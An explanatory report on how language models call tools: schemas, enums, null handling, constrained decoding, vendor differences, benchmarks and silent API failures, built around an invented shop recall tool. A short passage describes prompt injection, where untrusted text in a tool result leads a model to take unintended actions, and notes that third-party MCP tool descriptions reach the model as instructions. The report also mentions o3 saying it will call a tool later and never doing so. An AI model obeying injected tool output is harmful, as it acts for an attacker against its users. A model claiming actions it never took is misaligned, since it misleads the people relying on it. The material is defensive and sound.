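# Function calling: how language models are given tools, and how schemas, fixed options and null results affect their safety

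## What is function calling, and what happens during one call?

Function calling, or tool calling, lets a large language model request an action from a computer program. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database, look up today's prices or send an email. With function calling, a developer gives the model a list of tools. The model answers with the name of one tool and the values to use, and the developer's program runs the tool and sends back the result. Most AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task over many steps, depend on function calling.

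The model writes a request but doesn't run it. The application (the program that the developer built around the model) can run the request, hold it for a person's approval or discard it. OpenAI's developer guide to function calling says the application's code can take "actions suggested by the model". OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* warns that o3, a 2025 model, may write that it will call a tool in the background or later, and never produce the call. No tool runs in that case, because the application acts only on a call in the agreed format, not on a sentence such as "I'll check that now".

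The rest of this report uses the invented example of an online shop with an assistant, built on a language model, that answers customers' questions. One of the assistant's tools, `check_recall(product_id, register)`, looks up whether a product is under a safety recall. The register is "EU", "UK" or "US". The result has a single field, `recalled`, which is true, false or null. Null means the lookup gave no answer either way. The shop's developers could instead have given the assistant `http_request(method, url, headers, body)`, a general tool that sends any web request the model composes. The model could use it to check for a recall by fetching a page from the register's website, but could also use it for many other things.

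### One exchange, from definition to answer

Most of what passes between the model and the application is in JSON, a text format for data. A JSON object is a set of name-and-value pairs in braces, and an array is a list in square brackets. A single value can be a string in quotation marks, a number, `true`, `false` or `null`. `null` marks the absence of a value, and is distinct from `false`, zero, an empty list and a missing field.

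The developer starts by writing a tool definition. In OpenAI's layout, the shop's definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "check_recall",
  "description": "Look up one product in one recall register. Call this whenever a customer asks about a recall. In the result, recalled is true, false, or null if the register gave no answer.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
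    "properties": {
      "product_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The shop's product number, e.g. KT-204"
      },
      "register": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["EU", "UK", "US"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["product_id", "register"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The part under `parameters` is written in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which JSON values are valid. The keyword `type` sets the kind of value. Here, the arguments together form an object, and each argument is a string. `properties` names the arguments and gives each one its own schema. `enum` lists the allowed values, so `register` must be one of three strings. `required` lists the fields that must be present, and the rest are optional. `additionalProperties: false` forbids fields that the schema doesn't name, which JSON Schema allows by default. A `description`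 is written for the model, and a validator, which is a program that checks values against a schema, ignores it.

Under JSON Schema, a value must satisfy every keyword that applies to it. Developers who want to let the model leave an argument empty can write `"type": ["string", "null"]`, as OpenAI recommends for optional fields. But the example in OpenAI's guide pairs that type with an enum that lists only "celsius" and "fahrenheit", so null would fail validation. A developer who checks arguments with an ordinary validator therefore needs to add null to the enum as well. The `required` keyword does not rule out null, because it only checks that the field is present.

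An OpenAI function definition has five fields: type, name, description, parameters and `strict`, a switch that makes the model's arguments fit the schema. The schema covers only the arguments, and no field sets a format for the result. The meaning of a null in `recalled` therefore had to be explained in the description.

A customer now types: "Is there a recall on my KT-204 kettle? I bought it in Leeds." The application sends this question and the definition to the model in one request. To produce a good call, the model has to pick up that the question needs a lookup, copy the product number and infer from Leeds that the UK register is the right one. The schema helps with none of that inference, except by limiting the possible answers to three. The model returns:

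```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_71",
  "name": "check_recall",
  "arguments": "{\"product_id\": \"KT-204\", \"register\": \"UK\"}"
}
```

The arguments arrive as a string that itself contains JSON, and the application has to parse the string before it can use them. Then comes the execution, in which the model plays no part. The application matches the name to a piece of its own code and runs that code with the two arguments. One of OpenAI's samples does this with a plain list of cases, one branch per tool, and raises an error for any other name. Whatever checks the shop wants belong here: whether KT-204 is in the catalogue, say, or whether this customer has already made a hundred lookups today. For actions with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) advised developers to have the user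 confirm first. A recall lookup changes nothing, so the shop's code goes ahead and sends back:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_71",
  "output": "{\"recalled\": false}"
}
```

The identifier links this result to the call that prompted it. The developer chooses the format of the output, which can be JSON, an error code or plain text, and the model has to interpret whatever string it gets.

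The application sends the result to the model in a second request. Because the model keeps no memory between requests, this one must also include the definition, the question and the model's call, or a reference to a stored copy of them. The model then answers, "The UK register shows no recall for the KT-204." The model may instead respond to a result with another call, and the application repeats the steps until it receives an answer for the customer.

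If the UK register had been offline, the result should have been `{"recalled": null}`, and the assistant should have said that it could not find out. If the shop's code had written `false` instead, the customer would have received the same reassuring sentence as before, even though the model had made no error.

By default, the model decides whether to call a tool and how many calls to make. OpenAI's `tool_choice` setting lets developers require at least one call, force a specific function or prevent calls altogether. They can also restrict the model to a subset of the tools while keeping the full list in the prompt. But if the shop forced `check_recall` on every turn, even a question about opening hours would trigger a lookup, and the model would have to put something in `product_id`.

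A model may also return several calls at once. If a customer asks about both the UK and the EU, the model returns two calls, each with its own identifier. The application should be able to handle this, although setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to one call at a time. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, began to drop calls when a single step needed more than about 70 of them. A shop that wanted to check its entire catalogue would do better to loop through it in its own code.

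### How the definition reaches the model

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, rather than as JSON objects. Software must therefore convert the function definitions, the question and the results into that sequence. OpenAI says its software inserts the definitions into the system message, a block of standing instructions at the start of the conversation, using a syntax that the company trained the model on.

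The definitions therefore count against the model's context limit (the amount of text it can take in at once), and OpenAI bills them as input tokens, which is one of several reasons to keep the number of tools small. They also affect the model as the rest of the prompt does. For example, the sentence "Call this whenever a customer asks about a recall" works as an instruction even though it is in a field named `description`.

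OpenAI's guide to o3 and o4-mini compares two descriptions of the same text-search tool. One starts with the rules for building the argument, such as which characters to escape, and adds examples. The other starts with a general account of what the tool is good for. The rules-first version scored 6% higher on a test of tool-calling accuracy. OpenAI gives no sample size, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but an improvement is what we would expect if models treat descriptions as instructions.

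The mechanism is easiest to inspect in open models, whose makers publish the chat template, the fixed text layout into which software pours a conversation. Meta has published one for some of its Llama models that leaves a slot for function descriptions. To fill it, the software writes a line announcing a list of functions in JSON format, then loops over the tools and writes out the name, description and parameters of each, noting which parameters are required. The text around the slot tells the model that, if it needs a function, it should reply with a bracketed list of calls and nothing else. For the kettle, the model would produce:

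`[check_recall(product_id="KT-204", register="UK")]`

This looks like Python code, not JSON. Software on the receiving end recognises the pattern, parses it and gives the application a tool name and arguments. The template also contains special markers that show where each participant's text begins and ends, so the software can tell when the model has finished and parsing can start. The JSON call that a developer works with is therefore, at least for these models, a translation of what the model wrote.

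A template specifies a format, and training makes the model likely to produce it. OpenAI fine-tuned its first function-calling models (trained them further on examples of the wanted behaviour) to detect when the user's input calls for a function and to respond with JSON that fits the function's signature. This training is specific to the standard format. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI does not promise that its advice will hold if developers describe their tools in their own words in the prompt instead of using the `tools` field.

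The format of a call can affect how well a model performs. Patel and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers compared ordinary JSON calls with programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short Python script that calls the tools. Of 14 models, 11 did at least as well with scripts. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored around 80% with JSON but roughly 20 to 27 percentage points lower with scripts on the same tasks. They consistently wrote the two-character code for a line break where the script needed a real one, so the script failed to run. The researchers suspect that later training data fixed this fault. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since the newer GPT-5.6 models do not have it.

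Tool results sit in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the customer's question. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. The text can be in anything the model reads, including a web page, an email or a tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the application itself. OpenAI raised the problem on the day it launched function calling, citing a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data in a tool's output led a model to perform unintended actions. It then advised taking information only from trusted tools. That is practical for `check_recall`, because the shop controls the code that writes the result, but much harder for `http_request`, which returns whatever is on the page.

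### Where function calling came from

Researchers had language models using tools before any company offered function calling. *ReAct* (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, October 2022) prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia search, and pasted each result into the text before the model continued. *Toolformer* (Timo Schick and colleagues, February 2023) trained a model to use tools. The model inserted trial calls to tools such as a calculator into ordinary text, and the researchers trained it further on the calls whose results helped it predict the next words. In May 2023 Gorilla, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, released a model for writing calls to more than 1,600 programming interfaces.

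OpenAI launched function calling on June 13, 2023, for versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a blog note that day titled *OpenAI*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that it was in effect an implementation of the ReAct pattern. The comparison seems right for the loop, since both alternate between actions and results. The new parts were the training and the fixed format, which meant developers no longer had to extract a call from free-form text.

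The format was still unreliable. JSON mode, which OpenAI added later in 2023, produced valid JSON that didn't necessarily fit a particular schema. Structured Outputs, the feature behind the `strict` switch, fixed this by constraining the model's output to the developer's schema. OpenAI's help page dates the launch to June 2024, but its launch post, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, is dated August 6, 2024. The post is the more reliable source, partly because the model version it introduces has August 6 in its name.

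In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside programs, called MCP servers, that offer tools. Before then, developers generally wrote their own code to connect a model to each service. With MCP, the application requests a server's list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and schemas, and sends calls to the server, which runs them. For the model, the exchange is the same as the one described above. Other companies also support MCP. In OpenAI's interface, a developer supplies the server's address, can choose which of its tools to allow, and sets whether calls need approval.

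MCP changes who writes the definitions. The shop's developers wrote the description of `check_recall`. If the operator of a recall register offered the same tool through an MCP server, the operator's wording would go into the shop's prompt, and the model would probably treat it like any other instruction.

The basic loop of definition, call, execution and result is the same as in 2023, but the interfaces have continued to change. OpenAI says its models from GPT-5.4 onwards can search a large collection of tools and load a definition only when they need it. It also says that one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, accepts tools only through its newer Responses interface.

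### How well models do it

The usual benchmark for function calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which the Gorilla project launched in February 2024. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that such benchmarks had been hard to build partly because it was hard to judge whether a call is valid. BFCL parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each of its arguments, and compares the tree with a reference. This method scales to thousands of functions. Because it also needs no second language model as judge, *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses.

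The current version, V4, dates from July 2025. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the project's software package, divides the additions in V4 into web search, memory and format sensitivity, the last being how far a model's performance shifts with the format of the prompt and the call. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of a separate testing tool that includes the benchmark, counts 5,106 test items. They fall into five scored groups:

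| Group | What the model has to do | Items | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Live | Make the right call or calls for a curated question | 1,150 | 10% |
| Live | The same, for questions that users contributed | 1,351 | 10% |
| Hallucination | Make no call, because no tool fits | 1,124 | 10% |
| Multi-Turn | Handle a longer conversation, sometimes with a tool or an argument missing | 800 | 30% |
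| Agentic | Search the web, or store and retrieve information | 665 | 40% |

In one item from the Hallucination group, the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only tool available computes body mass index from a weight and a height. The correct response is to make no call. In the Multi-Turn group, some items leave out an argument that the tool requires, and the model should ask for it. In the shop example, the customer might not say where the kettle came from. If the model fills in "US" anyway, the call is valid but may go to the wrong register.

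The two hardest groups hold 29% of the items and carry 70% of the score, so the overall score mostly measures performance on long tasks. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory and long-horizon reasoning remained open challenges. The test still shows this gap, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score close to the ceiling on Non-Live items and still fail the multi-turn ones. In EvalScope's sample run, which is only an illustration because it used ten items per test, qwen-plus got all of the simple Python calls right but only two of the ten conversations with a missing argument. For a tool like `check_recall`, which usually needs a single call, a developer would learn more from the separate group scores than from a model's place in the ranking.

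Even the single-turn scores need careful interpretation. Patel and colleagues ran their 14 models on 309 single-turn items from V4. With ordinary JSON calls, accuracy ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, among the newest in the test, got 72.2%, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 81.9%. This gap is probably due to the scoring rather than to OpenAI's models becoming worse at calling tools in the twenty months between them. The scorer ignores punctuation and capital letters but otherwise accepts only calls that match the reference, so it counts a sensible argument in different words as an error. The researchers don't claim statistical significance for any single model.

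Some independent evidence supports that explanation. For *Forethought* (2026), three annotators spent about 89 hours in total reviewing failed cases from every benchmark in the paper. They found that the standard scoring in V4's multi-turn tests had repeatedly penalised functionally correct outputs. Some had reached the right end state by another valid route, and others differed only in formatting. The annotators may have helped develop the system under test, and nobody has audited their corrections, so their review shows that the problem exists but not how large it is. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines the problem more systematically by comparing the verdicts of BFCL and three other benchmarks with those of people who inspected the full record of a run and judged whether the user had got what they wanted.

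Some parts of V4 do not count towards the score. The formula omits format sensitivity, which is reported separately, according to a study guide by the GitHub user jonathanding. It also omits 16 items that test whether a model makes a call when a suitable tool is available.

About 71% of V4's items end with the model's first response, which is a larger gap for the recall assistant. These items check the tool's name and arguments, or that the model made no call, but they never return a result to the model. A model could answer all of them correctly and still tell a customer that `{"recalled": null}` means the kettle is safe. *Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes a smaller leaderboard built on BFCL, adds error handling and the interpretation of outputs to the list of things to test. None of V4's 22 test sets focuses on resistance to prompt injection.

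## What does a schema guarantee when the model's output is forced to fit it?

The definition of `check_recall` lists three registers, but how strictly the model is held to that list depends on how the software uses it. The software may only show the schema to the model, validate the finished arguments against it, or enforce it while the model is writing.

A schema that the model only reads works like any other part of the prompt. The model usually follows it but can still write something else. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects a whole number of passengers but may receive the text "two" or "2". In the shop, the model might write "United Kingdom" in a field that accepts only "UK".

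A validator catches such errors after the model has finished. The application can then reject the call and ask the model to try again, which takes another request. Developers can also learn from the rejection. Suppose a customer asks about the kettle without saying where they bought it, and the model writes "not stated" in `register`. The validator rejects the call, and developers can see from the log that the model was missing a fact.

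In constrained decoding, the software enforces the schema as the model writes, forbidding at each step every token that would break the format. "Not stated" can then never appear in `register`, so no call fails and the log contains nothing unusual. mistral.rs, an open-source program for running language models, applies the schema during decoding when `strict` is on, according to its documentation, *Strict tool calling*. With `strict` off, it still parses the call but doesn't force the arguments to fit the schema.

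When OpenAI launched schema enforcement in August 2024, it reported that its new GPT-4o model scored 100% with enforcement on its own test of complex schemas, while a GPT-4 model from June 2023 scored below 40%. A developer quotes these figures in *Strict mode does not enforce the JSON schema?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Most of the gap came from training, since OpenAI's launch post put the new model at 93% without enforcement. Enforcement removed the remaining failures.

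### How constrained decoding works

Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. For `check_recall`, a valid text opens with a brace, gives the name `product_id` and a string, then the name `register` and one of three values, and closes the brace. A schema this simple needs only a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a list of permitted moves from each. Recursive schemas, in which an object can contain others of its own kind to any depth, need a context-free grammar, because the software has to track how many brackets are still open. A participant in *Strict=True and Required Fields!*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, says that OpenAI uses context-free grammars for this reason.

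According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the first request with a new schema is slower because the schema must be compiled into a grammar. The company keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and abandons any compilation that takes longer than 180 seconds.

Generation then proceeds one token at a time:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as it would without a schema.
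2. The decoding software looks up the current position in the grammar and works out which tokens can come next.
3. It masks all other tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, which means scaling them up until they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, moves to the new position in the grammar and repeats the process until the text is complete.

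If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(t) is the probability that the model gave to token t, each allowed token gets the new probability

p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(a) over all tokens a in A)

An allowed token that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely after the invalid tokens are removed. The sum in the denominator is the share of probability the model originally gave to valid tokens. The finished arguments don't show this share, which could have been 0.99 or 0.01.

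### When a guess looks like a choice

Take the customer who didn't say where the kettle came from. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each possible value of `register` as one token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Value | Before masking | Three registers allowed | Null allowed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "EU" | 0.20 | 0.667 | 0.20 |
| "UK" | 0.04 | 0.133 | 0.04 |
| "US" | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
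| "not stated", or null in the last column | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

The probabilities of the three registers add up to 0.30, and dividing each by 0.30 gives the third column. The application will most likely receive "EU", as it would if the customer had mentioned living in Paris. The shop then looks up the EU register and reports what it finds there, even though the model had put 70% of its probability on the register being unknown.

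The last column rests on an assumption. Masking can't move the 0.70 from "not stated" to null by itself, because it only deletes options and rescales the rest. The model has to give null that probability, and it will do so only if it understands what null means here. The option therefore belongs in the description as well as in the list of allowed values:

```json
"register": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
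  "enum": ["EU", "UK", "US", null],
  "description": "Where the customer bought the product. Use null if they have not said."
}
```

The example in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* also leaves null out of the enum, which presumably works with OpenAI's own software. An engine that followed JSON Schema strictly would prevent the model from outputting null, so the model would again have to guess one of the listed values.

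Real values often take more than one token, which can distort the result further. Suppose the model's most likely answer is "Unknown" instead of "not stated", again with a probability of 0.70, and the tokeniser splits "UK", "US" and "Unknown" after the U. The first token is then "U" with a probability of 0.80 or "E" with 0.20, and the grammar allows both. After "U", only "K" and "S" are valid, so their probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06 are rescaled to 0.40 and 0.60. The final probabilities are 0.20 for "EU", 0.32 for "UK" and 0.48 for "US". The most likely valid answer has changed from "EU" to "US" only because "Unknown" starts with the same letter as "US". Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) described this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and proposed a sampling method that corrects it but requires drawing many samples.

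Sometimes a forced match is what the developer wants. In an example from *Parameter types for tool use (function calling)*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, a user asks for "vendor contacts". The tool accepts only "customer" or "supplier", and the model picks "supplier". If the user had asked for press contacts instead, both values would be wrong.

For the recall question, the best response is usually no call at all, but a question to the customer. Strict mode leaves room for this. As mistral.rs points out, it constrains the arguments only if the model decides to call the tool. A developer who forces a call removes that way out, and an unknown value in the enum is then the only means the model has of showing that the register is missing. The application must in turn treat null as a reason to ask, and not fill in a default register. (Null in a tool result raises different problems.)

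### What each company's rules enforce

All the large vendors offer some form of enforcement, but the rules differ enough that a schema written for one may fail with another.

OpenAI requires strict schemas to list every field under `required` and to set `additionalProperties` to false on every object, so an optional argument becomes a required one that may be null. If a developer asks for strict mode with a schema that breaks these rules, the request fails with an explanation. If the developer leaves `strict` out, OpenAI's newer Responses interface tries to convert the schema and, where it can't, falls back to best effort and shows `strict: false` in the response. The older Chat Completions interface defaults to best effort. The shop's definition doesn't mention `strict`, so its schema would normally be enforced through Responses but not through Chat Completions.

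Anthropic also requires `additionalProperties: false` but lets developers leave arguments out of `required`. It limits each request to 24 optional arguments because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar. It allows 16 arguments with several possible types, and every nullable argument counts toward that limit. A team with many tools could reach the limit, and might then prefer an ordinary string such as "not_stated" to null.

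| | How to switch on enforcement | How to leave an argument empty | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `strict: true` on the tool | Null only | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values |
| Anthropic | `strict: true` on the tool | Omit it or use null | 20 strict tools, 24 optional arguments, 16 with several types |
| Google | Through the function-calling mode | Omit it or use null | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |
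| Cohere | `strict_tools` for the whole request | Omit it, but each tool needs at least one required argument | 200 fields across all tools |

Google's modes combine two settings that other providers keep separate. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API* describes an Any mode, in which the model must call a function, and a Validated mode, in which it may call a function or answer in text. Validated seems better for a recall assistant because the model can still ask a question. In *Function calling schema inconsistencies between functionCallingConfig mode ANY and AUTO*, a user of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reports that objects with arbitrary keys came back wrong in Any mode but correctly in the default Auto mode. One possible explanation is that only Any mode uses a grammar, and that the grammar handles such objects badly, but this is a single report, and the user suspected a bug.

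The companies also support different keywords. OpenAI enforces numerical limits, array lengths and text patterns, except on models that a customer has fine-tuned. Google's *Structured outputs* lists numerical minimums and maximums among the supported keywords. Anthropic doesn't enforce numerical limits or string lengths, and its interface rejects schemas that contain them. Most of its software libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description, so a rule such as "at least 100" becomes text that the model reads but isn't forced to follow. Only some of the libraries check the finished output against the original schema.

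Anthropic documents two more surprises. The first is that its decoder doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, and any change is typically to the first letter of a word that follows a space. "EU" is probably safe, but "not stated" could come back as "not Stated" and fail an exact comparison without raising an error. The second is that if the developer doesn't know an object's keys in advance and so lists none, the grammar permits only an empty object, so the output fits the schema but omits the data.

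Independent tests show that engines differ as much as the documentation suggests. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on about 10,000 schemas from real use and on the official test suite for JSON Schema. The systems were the open-source engines Guidance, Outlines, llama.cpp and XGrammar, and the services of OpenAI and Google. The benchmark measured speed, the share of schemas each system could handle, and the quality of the answers. The best system supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. Constrained decoding could also speed up generation by about 50%, partly because an engine can fill in text such as a field name without running the model when only one continuation is valid.

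The benchmark also separates engines that refuse a schema from those that accept it and then let invalid output through. XGrammar refused the fewest features in the official test suite but let invalid output through most often. Refusal is better for a developer because it shows up before the tool goes into use. The rankings are out of date. Anthropic's feature was not in the test, and Google has since extended its support for schemas, as its *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes.

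### Does a forced format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, August 2024) is the best-known objection to strict formats. It reported that models did worse on reasoning tasks, including school mathematics and joining the last letters of a list of words, when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. A strict format sometimes helped with classification, where the model picks a label from a list, and choosing one of three registers is much closer to that than to mathematics.

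Some of the damage came from the order of the fields. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning can only improve an answer that comes after it. Tam and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field when it did the last-letter task in JSON mode. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, which compares free-form and structured answers from Gemini 1.5, traces a similar fault to Google's Python library. The library didn't keep the fields in the order the developer chose, so the answer could come first.

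Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind Outlines, replied in *Say What You Mean* in November 2024. He repeated three of the reasoning tasks with a small Llama 3 model, using comparable prompts for the structured and free versions and leaving room to reason in both. The structured version did slightly better on all three. Kurt's employer sells constrained decoding, so his result needed outside support. Geng and colleagues provided some when they found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4% on similar tasks. Several of them also developed Guidance, one of the engines they compared, but the gains weren't limited to it.

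*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains how both sides could be right. A grammar that permits only the final answer prevents the model from writing intermediate steps, and the researchers argue on theoretical grounds that this limits the problems it can solve. Their method lets the model write freely first and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it. This method scored up to 10 percentage points higher than both fully constrained and unconstrained generation on two tests of symbolic reasoning.

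The objection therefore applies to schemas that demand an answer before any reasoning, but only weakly to strict formats in general. These experiments mostly used small or older models, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Many current models also reason in a separate block before they write a call, which gives them the space that *CRANE* recommends. `check_recall` takes only two short arguments, so its format should barely affect the model's performance.

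Developers who put an explanation in the schema should check the order of the fields. OpenAI returns fields in the schema's order. Anthropic moves required fields ahead of optional ones, so an optional explanation would come after the required answer it was meant to improve. Marking both as required fixes this. Anthropic also advises asking for a short explanation, because a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse.

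### What the application still has to check

Strict tool use does not fully guarantee even the format of a tool call, so Anthropic overstates its effect when it tells developers there is "no need to validate and retry tool calls". Anthropic's own list of exceptions says the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit halfway through an object. A refusal has the same status code as a successful request, so the application has to check the stated reason for stopping.

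Enforcement may also be off when the developer believes it is on. In *Strict mode does not enforce the JSON schema?*, a developer set `strict` to true in early 2025, showed the model an invalid example in the prompt, and usually got invalid arguments back. Another participant blamed parallel calls, which at the time could bypass the grammar. The developer also noticed that OpenAI's dashboard displayed these functions as `strict: false`. OpenAI now says that strict mode switches off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn. Checking the arguments with an ordinary validator takes a few lines of code and catches the invalid ones in all of these cases.

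However, validation doesn't check whether a value is true. The grammar for `product_id` accepts any string, so KT-240 would pass in place of KT-204. A stricter pattern can still let a wrong value through. In one of Cohere's examples, the tool accepts only three capital letters followed by four digits, and when the user types "7374 hgY", the model sends "HGY7374". That is probably what the user meant, but a model that had misread the code would also have produced three letters and four digits. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema, and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it. The shop's code should look up the product number in the catalogue before it queries a register.

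Strict mode guarantees that the tool exists, but the schema does not show that the model chose the right one. In the benchmark item about the area of a triangle, the only tool computes body mass index. A model could send the triangle's base as the weight and its height as the height, and the call would pass every format check because both are numbers.

A schema also doesn't check who is making a request. If the assistant had a tool `cancel_order(order_id)`, one customer could supply another customer's order number and the arguments would still be valid, as would those of a call caused by a prompt injection. The application has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in account. Better still, it could supply the order number itself from an order the customer has selected on the page, since OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that their code already has.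 Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* recommends proper authorisation for calls to outside services and, like OpenAI, user confirmation before consequential calls.

Good schema design can reduce the number of checks needed. OpenAI's guide criticises `toggle_light(on, off)`, which takes two true-or-false arguments, because a model can set both to true. A single argument limited to the values "on" and "off" (an enum) rules that out. An enum may also lead the model to the right value more often, an effect researchers have measured separately.

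These checks belong in the code that runs the tool, because that code can't rely on what happened earlier. If the operator of a recall register offered `check_recall` through an MCP server, calls would arrive from many applications. Some would use constrained decoding, others would show the model the schema without enforcing it, and an attacker might write a request by hand. The server receives only the arguments, which don't show how they were produced.

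## What goes wrong when allowed values are described in prose instead of listed?

Strict mode enforces only what the schema specifies. Suppose the shop's developers had declared `register` as an ordinary string and written "The recall register, e.g. 'EU'" in its description. For a customer in Leeds, the model might then write "GB", a sensible guess because it is the international country code for the United Kingdom. The call would pass every format check. A register service that supports only "UK" could reject the value with an error. It could also report success and return no records, and the shop would then tell the customer that the kettle is safe.

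Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, measured how often commercial web services accept a value they don't understand, and what language models then tell their users. One of these services searches a database of people and can filter them by seniority and by company size. The researchers sent it four requests that differed only in those filters:

| Seniority | Company size | People found |
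|---|---|---|
| "vp" | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| "vice_president" | "51,200" | 0 |
| "vp" | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| "vp" | no filter | 160,884 |

The service expects "vp" for vice presidents and a comma in the size range. All four responses had HTTP status 200, the code for success, and none contained an error message. A model that wrote "vice_president" would get no results, which could wrongly suggest that companies with 51 to 200 employees have no vice presidents. The service ignored the size filter when the range had a hyphen, so a model that wrote it that way would get the same number of people as a search with no size filter.

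These are silent failures, meaning calls that report success although the result is missing, wrong or answers a different question. The ignored filter is harder to notice because a careful reader might be suspicious of an empty list, but probably not of a long list of real vice presidents, even though most of them work at companies of the wrong size.

### How to detect a silent failure

One response can't show whether a filter worked. Li and colleagues therefore compare three requests for each parameter: one without the filter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. For each response, they record the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five rows. If the service accepts the altered value, they classify the outcome as follows:

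- Normalised: the results match those for the valid value, so the service understood the variant. This is not a failure.
- Silent empty: the altered value returns nothing, although the valid one returns something.
- Silent drop: the results match those of the request without the filter.
- Silent coercion: the results match neither, so the service read the value as something else.

The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as "usa" for "us", "latest" for "newest", a plural, a capital letter or a misspelt parameter name.

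Live data can change between two requests, and the change can look like a failure, so the researchers sent each unfiltered request twice and left out five endpoints (addresses that each offer one operation) where the results didn't repeat. They also left out 42 of 135 parameters because even the valid value had no visible effect. Some of those filters may never work, so the study probably undercounts silent drops.

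The comparison can't detect a fault that the researchers call semantic downgrade, in which the model weakens the request to fit the documented options. They found it in a car-listing service that describes one field as "Vehicle condition: used or new." The service also accepts "cpo", for certified pre-owned, but the description omits it. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent "used" in all 23 calls, and the service returned 21 plausible rows. "Used" is a valid value and the filter worked, so only someone who knows what the user asked for can see the problem.

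With "cpo" in an enum, semantic downgrades fell from 23 of 179 calls to 0 of 176. But an incomplete enum can cause the same fault. If the shop added the UK register to its system but forgot to add "UK" to the enum, the model might look up the Leeds kettle in the EU register.

### How common are unlisted values?

Li and colleagues also audited 2,501 public OpenAPI documents, which describe web interfaces in a standard format that software can read. Of the 721,320 parameters in these documents, 7.5% had an enum. Only 15.2% had any constraint that the audit counted as machine-checkable: an enum, a text pattern, a named format such as a date, or a numerical limit. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared in a description but not in the schema.

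These figures make the problem look larger than it is. Many parameters, such as a person's name, need no list. The audit also doesn't count types as constraints, although a true-or-false field is already limited by its type. The documents average almost 300 parameters each, and one gap puts a document in the 40.1%. Only 0.3% of all parameters had a list of values that appeared in prose alone.

The share was higher, at 2.4% of 1,966 parameters, in the catalogue of Monid, which offers many vendors' data services through a single interface. The researchers suggest that software generates many public documents from source code, where the lists already exist, while people write descriptions for AI agents by hand. If so, the problem is more common in tools built for language models than in web interfaces generally.

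### What happened in the live tests

Researchers used Monid to send altered values to services from 27 vendors, and scored 219 of these tests. In 47 tests, the service interpreted the altered value correctly. Of the other 172, 111 involved a constraint stated in the schema, and all of these returned an explicit error. The remaining 61 involved a constraint stated only in the description, and 44 of these failed without reporting an error.

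The perfect score reveals little about the vendors, because Monid checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Its validator produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The test shows that a validator can enforce a listed constraint without the vendor's help, but not that an enum is useful when nothing checks it.

When constraints were stated only in prose, roughly three quarters of Li and colleagues' tests failed silently. The main results report 44 silent failures in 61 tests. The appendix's figures total 64 in 82, probably because they include the unstable endpoints that the main results leave out. Li and colleagues conclude that the form of a constraint predicts a silent failure and the vendor does not, but their appendix suggests that the vendor matters too. Three vendors failed silently in all 35 cases, while another returned an error in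 12 of 19.

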